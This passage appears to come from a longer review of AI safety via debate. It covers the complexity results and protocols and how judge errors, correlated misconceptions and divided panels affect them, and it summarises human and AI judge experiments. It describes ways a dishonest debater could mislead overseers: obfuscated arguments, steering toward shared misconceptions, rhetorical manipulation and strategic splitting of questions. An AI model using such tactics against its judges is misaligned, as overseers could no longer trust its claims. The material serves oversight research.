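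The same problem can arise at the top of the ranking. If a company's official processes have the last word, rather than any one employee, a rogue manager can't simply claim to speak for the company. But if one official orders a shutdown and another countermands it, the model has to determine which of them followed the process, and it may have only their word for it. Critch and Krueger's question of when an institution is united enough to count as one stakeholder then becomes a practical one. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that deciding whose interests take precedence is partly a governance choice, which technical work can't make. Carey and Everitt suggest that control by a democratic process might be better than control by individual users, but warn that such a process can also produce inappropriate requests.

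## Does debate still favour the right answer when judges disagree?

Even an overseer whose authority nobody disputes may be unable to tell whether a system has done good work. A plan or program can be too long to read, or can depend on things the overseer doesn't understand. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI systems to argue about such work before a human judge. They proved that in an idealised version of this debate, a judge who can only make quick checks can settle much harder questions. The proof assumes a single judge whose quick checks are always correct.

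### How a debate works

Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, see a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and the judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each system for winning, and only one can win.

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where the judge should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them sees no way to change the judge's mind. The judge doesn't have to hear everything about both places, because each side picks the objection that matters most.

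Debate favours the right answer only if lying in front of the judge is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test with experiments.

### What the theorem proves

Let H be the judge, modelled as an algorithm that reads a question q and some statements and answers yes or no. Its running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question, which is the usual definition of a quick check. If one system offers an argument x and nobody replies, the judge can confirm a yes when

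there is an x such that H(q, x) = yes.

If Bob can reply with y, Alice can win when

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = yes.

Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every". Irving and colleagues prove that if the number of statements can also grow polynomially, debate with optimal play can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous number of steps. The proof is short because complexity theorists already knew that every such problem can be written in this alternating form for a suitable H.

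Suppose Alice and Bob debate how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰. Alice states the total and how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, either the two half counts don't add up to it or at least one of them is wrong. Bob points to a wrong half, Alice splits it again, and after 100 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check some additions and test whether that one number, out of about 10³⁰, is prime.

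The theorem lets us choose H to suit the problem, so the judge's checks are correct by construction. It does not show whether a person would be such a judge.

### Cheaper debates

In the original theorem, an honest debater may need unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removes this requirement for arguments that people could check in full, given enough time. In one of its protocols, Alice writes out the whole computation, Bob points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater needs little more computing power than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the task.

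Writing out a whole argument takes a lot of work, but letting Alice reveal it piece by piece allows a dishonest strategy called an obfuscated argument. Suppose she claims that a large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the candidate factors into ten ranges and says that no range contains a factor. A fast test shows both debaters that she is wrong, but neither can find a factor, so Bob doesn't know which range to challenge.

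*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reduces Bob's task to giving a probability for each of Alice's claims. Alice wins points by showing that one of his probabilities is too high or too low. In this example, Bob can give each range a 10% chance of containing a factor. Alice can't tell where he is wrong any better than he can, so she gains very little.

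However, Alice can lose with a true argument if its conclusion is too sensitive to errors in its parts. Her argument must be stable, which means that if each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ · ε, for some modest number ρ. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most of them do has a ρ of 4. A July 2026 version of the paper corrects an earlier definition of stability that had caused an error in the main theorem.

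The judge may need to read very little of a debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove that if debate can settle a problem efficiently, it can do so with a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, which they put at around 20 bits for a million-bit input. The saving again comes from letting Bob point to an error. If a circuit of a million logic gates can compute the answer, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob disputes and three more to check it, so the outcome depends on that one check.

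### One source of answers

All of these theorems assume a single source of checks, which the 2023 and 2025 papers call the human judgement oracle. The 2023 paper describes tasks where "correctness is defined by human judgement", and in prover-estimator debate the oracle decides the last round. The 2026 paper uses a fixed mathematical function and lists debates that draw on human values as an open problem.

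In these theorems, the right answer is therefore the one the oracle's judgements would lead to if someone had time to apply them all. Real judges can depart from this model by making random mistakes, making the same mistakes as each other, or disagreeing.

### Random mistakes

The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues also covers an oracle whose answers vary at random. In their example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn, and asks for a review that leaves out studies with clear flaws. Alice, one of the two debaters, excludes a study and estimates a 75% probability that a human rater would call it flawed. If Bob, the other debater, objects, the question goes to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who call the study flawed is close enough to 75%.

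The number of answers needed depends on how much small errors can build up. If changing every such probability by at most δ changes the probability of the final result by less than K · δ, the judge needs a number of answers proportional to K², however long the task is. The honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate raises that figure. But the constants in the proof are so large that, for K = 1, they give about 20 million human answers to one disputed question.

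So the guarantee still holds when judges make random mistakes, provided that each answer is independent of the others. The usual argument for asking several judges, Condorcet's jury theorem, also requires independence. Condorcet published it in 1785, as *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) recounts. The theorem applies to an odd number of judges choosing between two answers. If each judge has the same probability of being right, above one half, and their mistakes are independent, the majority becomes more accurate as the group grows, approaching 100% accuracy.

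The size of the majority also affects how likely it is to be right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the example of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, with a coin toss to settle ties, but only 84.5% of the time when they split 8 to 6.

### Mistakes that judges share

Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe whatever they want to hear, and suggested a majority vote of several judges as one remedy. Voting helps much less if the judges want to hear the same thing.

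Suppose judges are right 80% of the time on most questions. On a fifth of questions, a common misconception makes each of them right only 30% of the time. A single judge is then right 70% of the time overall, as in the last example, but adding judges has a different effect:

| Number of judges | Majority right if mistakes are independent | Majority right with the shared misconception |
|---|---|---|
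| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 80% |

With the shared misconception, no panel is right more than about 81% of the time, and accuracy approaches 80% for very large panels. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that, as a panel grows, the error rate of its majority vote approaches the probability that shared circumstances make each judge more likely to be wrong than right.

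Adding judges can even make the verdict worse, as *Bridging Dependence* (2026) also notes. Suppose each judge is right 95% of the time on 40% of questions and 45% of the time on the other 60%. One judge is right 65% of the time overall, but a majority of 1,001 judges is right only about 40% of the time.

Correlation is less harmful if it never makes the judges worse than chance, because the majority still approaches certainty as judges are added, though slowly. *Odds Law* calculates that with a correlation of 0.1 between votes, the vote share of a thousand judges varies as much as that of about ten independent ones. Choosing judges whose mistakes tend to offset one another can help. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes Ladha's result that negative dependence between groups can make a majority more accurate, even when some voters are poorly informed.

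These calculations assume questions arrive at random, but debaters choose what to argue about. If all the judges share a misconception about one question in a thousand, a dishonest debater has a reason to steer the debate towards that question.

### Letting one debater overrule the judge

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a way to allow for such mistakes without knowing where they are. It assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions. Alice tries to prove a claim and Bob tries to defeat it. Bob may mark at most a fraction ε of all possible questions, and if the debate reaches a marked question, he can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. If both have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that no such set of changes can defeat.

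For example, suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 0.2%, so Bob can change two answers. If Alice's argument needs every step to hold, Bob can win by changing one answer. If she has three arguments that are each sufficient and have no questions in common, he can break only two, so she wins.

Bob may mark far too many questions to list. Irving proposes freezing a copy of Bob at the start and asking it, whenever a question comes up, whether Bob has marked it. A random sample of questions shows whether the copy marks too many. Because the copy is frozen at the start, Bob must plan his objections in advance, which could be very hard.

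The fraction ε is also undefined until we specify whether it covers the questions people normally answer or those that trained debaters end up asking. People might get only one in a thousand ordinary questions wrong, but nearly all of the debaters' unusual ones. A low error rate on ordinary questions therefore doesn't prove that debate is safe. We can observe which questions debaters ask, but we would still have to assume that judges seldom get them wrong.

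The researcher Wei Dai asked how anyone could check the value of ε when many of the questions have no known answers to compare with the judge's. He also offered a pessimistic analogy, in which the debate is about whether a program ever stops and an oracle answers such questions about all programs. Only a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers bear on this program, so Bob can change all of those, and Alice can win only if she can prove the answer without the oracle.

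The earlier example has the same weakness. If there were a million possible questions instead of 1,000, an ε of 0.2% would let Bob change 2,000 answers, which is enough to break Alice's three lines of argument unless they are very long and redundant.

In reply to the first point, Irving said that a team of experts with more time can sometimes give more accurate answers, which provides an estimate of ε if we know the distribution of questions. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it slightly, an option Irving called "not amazing". This finds the largest ε that still allows useful progress, which may be smaller than the judge's real error rate. Irving did not respond to the analogy. In his protocol, Bob does see the question before he marks anything, as Wei Dai had assumed.

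### When majorities accept the parts but reject the whole

Judges who make no mistakes can still cause trouble if they disagree. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, Grandi and Porello, 2014) describes a well-known legal example by Kornhauser and Sager, in which three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. She is liable if there was a binding contract (A) and she broke it (B).

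| | A | B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both parts and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. In 2002, List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. When propositions are logically connected like this, no procedure can always give complete and consistent verdicts if it treats all judges alike and decides every proposition by the same rule, using only the votes on that proposition.

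A court can avoid the inconsistency by voting only on the parts and deducing the conclusion from them, or by voting only on the conclusion. In this case, the defendant loses under the first procedure and wins under the second.

The debate papers don't discuss this dilemma, so this example is an inference from their rules. Suppose Alice says that the defendant is liable and splits her claim into A and B. Bob can dispute either part, but a majority upholds whichever he picks, so Alice wins. If the judges had voted on the whole claim, she would have lost two to one.

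The longer an argument is, the more the majority's votes on its steps can differ from the judges' views of the whole argument. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, and each of 100 judges rejects a different one. Then 99 judges accept each step, but none accepts the whole argument.

The 2023 protocol for random answers doesn't resolve the dilemma either. If it asks separately drawn judges about A and B, both judges say yes with probability 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9. The theorem covers only questions on which this probability is above 2/3 or below 1/3, so it gives no guarantee here.

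### Choosing how to split a question

Alice could also have won by arguing the opposite, that the defendant is not liable. "A and B" is logically equivalent to two claims taken together: that at least one of A and B is true, and that A and B are either both true or both false. All three judges accept the first claim, but Judges 2 and 3 reject the second. Alice can therefore argue that the second claim is false, and a majority will agree.

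If the rules only let Bob dispute one of Alice's steps, she can win with either answer by splitting the problem into steps in a suitable way. In prover-estimator debate, she chooses both how to split the problem and which part to examine next. Training would then reward her for knowing how the judges disagree and give her no reason to prefer either answer.

The debate theorems technically still hold when judges disagree, because any list of yes and no answers can serve as an oracle, including a list of majority verdicts. Debate correctly finds the conclusion that follows from those answers under a given way of splitting the question into subquestions. Every logically valid split leads to the same conclusion when there is one consistent judge, but different splits can lead to different conclusions when a panel is divided, so "the right answer" is undefined until somebody chooses the split.

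A higher threshold can prevent this. If more than 75% of judges accept A and more than 75% accept B, fewer than half reject at least one of them, so a majority accepts both. An argument with 100 steps would need more than 99.5% support for each step. But a high threshold lets a few stubborn judges block a sound argument. Stable arguments can tolerate more dissent. If at most a fraction ε of judges dissent from the majority on each part, at most a fraction ρ · ε reach a different conclusion, so the dilemma can't arise when ρ · ε is below one half. In the drug studies example, where ρ is 4, the dilemma can't arise if fewer than one judge in eight dissents on each study.

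Larger panels make a dilemma less likely only in some populations. Liu and Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, study judges whose underlying views can follow any pattern, with independent noise added to each. As the number of judges n grows, the worst-case probability of a dilemma either stays above a fixed level or falls to zero, sometimes exponentially fast and sometimes only like 1/√n. It stays above a fixed level if a third of the population agrees with each judge in the table.

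The judges can also exploit the procedure by lying. Judge 2 accepts A but thinks the defendant isn't liable. If Judge 2 falsely rejects A, then A gets only one vote out of three, and Alice's claim of liability fails. Endriss and colleagues prove that finding such a lie is computationally hard in general when the group votes on the parts, but it is easy in a small case like this one.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

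The question of whether a defendant signed a contract has the same right answer whoever judges the case. If judges disagree about a fact like this, some of them are mistaken, and splitting the question into parts can make the panel more accurate.

Suppose A and B are both true, and each of 101 judges is right about each one 60% of the time, independently. If the judges vote on A and B separately, majorities uphold both about 96% of the time. If they vote on the whole claim "A and B" instead, each judge accepts it only 36% of the time, and a majority accepts it about 0.2% of the time. Voting on the parts can lose this advantage if judges share misconceptions.

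Now suppose the judges are deciding whether a town should build a museum. They must say whether it is worth the money and whether the proposed site is acceptable, and their answers follow the same pattern as in the table. A majority accepts the cost and a majority accepts the site, but two of the three judges don't want this museum built. Nobody has made a mistake. As with choosing a welfare function, no further evidence would show whether to follow the vote on the museum or the votes on its cost and site.

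Conflicting values can also leave a debate with no winning answer. Irving and colleagues point out that if a judge can rank any two holiday destinations, Alice can win a two-statement debate only by naming the best one, since Bob would otherwise name a better one. But if three judges decide by majority, and rank the destinations from best to worst as Alaska, Bali, Hawaii; Bali, Hawaii, Alaska; and Hawaii, Alaska, Bali, then Bob can always name a place that two of the three prefer to Alice's.

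If each debate instead goes to one judge drawn at random, there is usually a best strategy, which is to defend whatever most judges will uphold. In the 60/40 population, both systems would learn to argue for X, although Y is better on average.

Many practical questions combine facts and values. Whether to lower a speed limit depends on how many lives it would save and on how much delay is acceptable to save them. A debate could address the first part and leave the second to an open vote. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) likewise lists biased judgement and contested values as separate obstacles to human supervision. But debaters who expect to lose the vote have a reason to present a question of value as one of fact, for example by arguing over whether a road is "dangerous".

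Irving's rule for overruling the judge could offer some protection here, although he designed it to handle the judge's mistakes. If Alice can win even when Bob changes any fraction ε of the judge's answers, she would also win by the standards of any other judge who disagrees with the original on no more than that fraction of questions. If a question depends on a few answers that the judges disagree about, Bob could defeat a claim on either side, and the debate would leave the question open.

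## What have experiments with divided or biased judges found?

Several experiments have tested whether debate favours the truth when judges already hold an opinion, sometimes a false one. Most use questions with a known answer, so researchers can count how often the judge is right.

The usual comparison is with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that researchers have assigned to it. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, so a judge who always believed the adviser would be right 50% of the time.

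### Judges who start from opposite beliefs

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked whether debate helps people on both sides of a public controversy. They recruited 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. Half of the participants accepted mainstream scientific views on the disease and half were sceptical. In each debate, a participant recorded a verdict, followed three rounds of argument between two copies of GPT-4o, and gave a final verdict. There were 448 debates and 448 sessions with a single adviser.

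Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose topics on which people have weaker opinions, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. They ran five experiments with 507 people, each of whom saw only one debate or adviser. Participants first chose between two general statements, such as whether or not humans have managed to build reliable supersonic aircraft, and about half chose the false one. They then judged a related claim before and after two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated it. For example, they judged whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them.

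The percentages of correct verdicts were:

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before adviser | After adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues: mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 56.0 |
| Rahman and colleagues: sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| Carro and colleagues: true general belief | 61.7 | 70.2 | 60.4 | 58.3 |
| Carro and colleagues: false general belief | 20.0 | 44.4 | 37.5 | 34.4 |

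In the COVID-19 study, debate raised accuracy by about 7 points for both mainstream and sceptical judges. Its advantage over the single adviser was larger for mainstream judges (15.2 points) than for sceptical ones (4.7 points, not statistically significant) because the adviser misled mainstream judges more often. When the adviser argued against a correct verdict, mainstream judges kept that verdict only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptics.

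The two groups were less divided than their general views suggest. Before the debates, the sceptics were only about 2 points less accurate than the mainstream judges. The study is therefore weak evidence about panels where a false belief determines most judges' verdicts.

In Carro and colleagues' harder test, debate raised accuracy across both groups from 41.3% to 57.6%. Of the 92 debate judges, 19 switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 switched the other way. The single adviser left accuracy roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after), but judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

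Becoming unsure and guessing could explain why the judges who started at 20% accuracy improved, but it would have lowered the other group's accuracy, which rose from 62% to 70%. That rise was a net change of only four people, and neither group's improvement is significant on its own, so the evidence that debate helps overall is stronger than the evidence for its effect on either group. The judges who started with the false belief were still wrong more often than right.

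### Judges who know the AI's answer

In practice, a judge may know which answer an AI system prefers and that the system is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested two simple kinds of help for judges in this situation.

In the first study, 192 people each discussed four hard questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, with a chatbot. Half the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers, which amounts to a one-round debate. They were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference too small to show that the arguments helped overall. The chatbot's direct answer was right for three of the four questions, or 75%. Reading both arguments did improve accuracy where the chatbot's direct answer was wrong, but the researchers had not planned this comparison.

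In the second study, 106 freelancers each read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half of them also received a list of questions to look into, written by GPT-4. The list did not help, as the freelancers who received it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. In both groups, the research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any part of its argument. Ten people who researched the questions without seeing an AI answer were also right 73% of the time.

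Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more encouraging experiment from 2022, in which Bowman and colleagues found that people using a chatbot did better than people or the chatbot alone. The reanalysis found that, on factual questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the chatbot were less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues infer that many participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the chatbot on the rest. This strategy works only while people know things that the AI doesn't. However, people may have talked to the chatbot longer on harder questions, which would produce the same pattern.

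These results look worse for oversight than those of the other two studies, but the comparison is more demanding. A judge who always agreed with the AI would be right 75% of the time here, compared with 50% in the single-adviser experiments. None of the groups in the table above reached 75% after a debate, although their questions were different. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a report on experiments with code and logic problems, likewise notes that debate has looked best when compared with an adviser who is wrong half the time, and when debaters can bring up evidence that the judge lacks. In the published version of their paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) warn that their results apply only to the simple methods they tested and reveal little about how well better methods might work.

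### Debaters who use rhetorical tricks

A debater might also win by exploiting the way people judge arguments. For *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) wrote debates about four detective stories with known solutions. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In 64 of the 68 debates, one side used a technique meant to sway the judge: repeating information from early in the debate, logical fallacies, unnecessary jargon or extra length. The researchers gave these techniques to the truthful side as often as to the other side.

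Each of 369 participants judged one debate and received a small bonus for choosing the real culprit. The techniques shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If two sides were otherwise evenly matched, the side using a technique would win about 59% of the time. Estimates for the individual techniques ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant by itself.

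The study's design probably makes debate look more vulnerable than it is. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one of six AI models in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. They also rewrote only the manipulating side's speeches, so the opponent could not point out the trick, even though exposing bad arguments is one of the main things debate is supposed to do.

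Speaking order seemed to matter more than the techniques. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the order was fixed within each story, so this compares two stories with two others, and differences between the stories may explain some of the gap. In an earlier study by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, an AI judge favoured whoever spoke second.

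Recognising manipulation may help judges resist it. The 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulating side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But the researchers asked about manipulation only after the verdict, so some participants may have accused the side they had already rejected.

Liu and colleagues instructed the debaters to use these techniques, so their experiment does not show whether training would produce them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that training AI systems through debates on mathematics made them less likely to exploit flaws in an AI judge. The paper still predicts that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

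### Panels of human judges

Carro and colleagues also asked whether several judges do better than one. After the experiments, they grouped people who had read the same debate into 72 panels of three and counted the verdicts each person had given before any discussion. A simple majority was right in 43.1% of panels before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Giving more confident judges more weight raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

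Most of this improvement comes from the debate, not the voting. In the three experiments that supplied the panels, about 59% of individual judges were right after the debate. A majority of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 63% of the time, which is close to what the simple majorities achieved.

The average also hides a large difference between panels. In half of them, most members started with the false general belief. With weighted votes, these panels were right 44.4% of the time after the debate, compared with 86.1% for the rest. Adding more judges with the same false belief would probably lower accuracy further, since each is wrong more often than right.

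Discussion did not help either. In one of these experiments, 127 people then discussed the debate in small online groups for 3 to 10 minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. When 105 people instead discussed it with two AI models, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

### Panels of AI judges

The results for AI judges were less consistent. Carro and colleagues used models weaker than the debaters as judges and gave each one a true or false general belief in its instructions. Debate strengthened whichever belief Claude Sonnet 4 had been given. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with true beliefs and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with false ones. GPT-4o's accuracy improved by 7 points overall and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 10. Without an assigned belief, the accuracy of the small open model Gemma-3-4B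 fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Rahman and colleagues had found AI judges more promising. Models that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after debates, compared with 70.1% for human judges. The results may differ between the studies because the assigned beliefs overrode the models' existing knowledge to different degrees. Carro and colleagues acknowledge a conflict in their instructions to judges, who were supposed to answer from an assigned perspective but abandon it if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

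Voting did not significantly improve the AI panels' accuracy, and neither did increasing their size from three judges to seven. Discussion had different effects depending on who was on the panel. The table shows how often judges in the minority after the debate changed their answer during the discussion:

| Panel | Minority judges with the true belief who gave way | Minority judges with the false belief who gave way |
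|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three varied judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven varied judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the uniform panels, judges holding a correct minority view gave way more often than those holding a wrong one, even though in panels of three they had reported slightly more confidence. In the varied panels, judges holding a wrong minority view gave way more often. The difference between uniform and varied panels was statistically clear only with seven judges. Discussion raised the accuracy of the seven varied judges from 58.3% to 64.3%, while requiring three copies of one model to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

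It is hard to tell why the varied panels did better. They combined different models with different demographic identities, and either could have helped. Judges in these panels also held their assigned false beliefs least strongly, so those beliefs may have been easier to overcome.

### Choosing a panel

A developer using human panels usually won't know which of the judges' beliefs are false, but can ask about their general views beforehand and avoid panels on which one view dominates. In Carro and colleagues' main debate experiment, judges who started with true beliefs were right 70.2% of the time after the debate, compared with 44.4% for judges who started with false ones. Judges on a panel with equal numbers of each would average 57.3%, so if their mistakes were independent, the majority of a large panel would usually be right. If the panel included only judges who started with false beliefs,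 the majority would usually be wrong.

It also seems better to collect votes before judges talk to each other, when their confidence is a more useful guide to accuracy. Human judges who reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100 after the debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges in the same sample. Discussion raised people's confidence without making them more accurate. Other sensible precautions are to keep the AI's preferred answer from the judges and to show half of them the debate with the speaking order reversed.

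These precautions may not be enough against a debater that steers towards questions on which even a balanced panel shares a false belief. Carro and colleagues note that their debaters defended assigned statements, so the results describe only average performance.

### Disagreements about values

All the accuracy results above concern factual questions. Carro and colleagues left out questions without an objective answer because a change of mind on such a question doesn't show that anyone's judgement has improved.

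Their 2025 study comes closest to testing conflicting values. Four AI models debated 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions of opinion. Before choosing a side, each model read a description of a judge whose values conflicted with the model's own views. The models tended to choose the side the described judge would favour, which suggests that a judge's expected values can influence which position debaters defend. But the real judge was a single AI model instructed to be objective, so the study could not show what happens when judges hold different values.

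Two other studies each have part of the necessary design. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) used a panel of AI judges for 60 debates with no established right answer, and only 38.3% of the decisions were unanimous. The paper excluded the panel's decisions from its main findings as too unreliable, and a split vote alone can't show whether the judges had different standards or were just inconsistent. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) gave AI models Republican, Democratic and neutral identities, but these models were debaters, not judges.

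*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists "moral blind spots" among the systematic errors that human judges make. Calling them errors treats at least some moral disagreement as a mistake, which is a contested view.

An experiment on conflicting values would need a measure other than accuracy. Researchers could record the judges' values beforehand, then test whether a panel's verdict changes when the debaters divide the same question into different parts. The discursive dilemma implies that it sometimes will, but no judges in these studies voted on both the parts of an argument and the whole.
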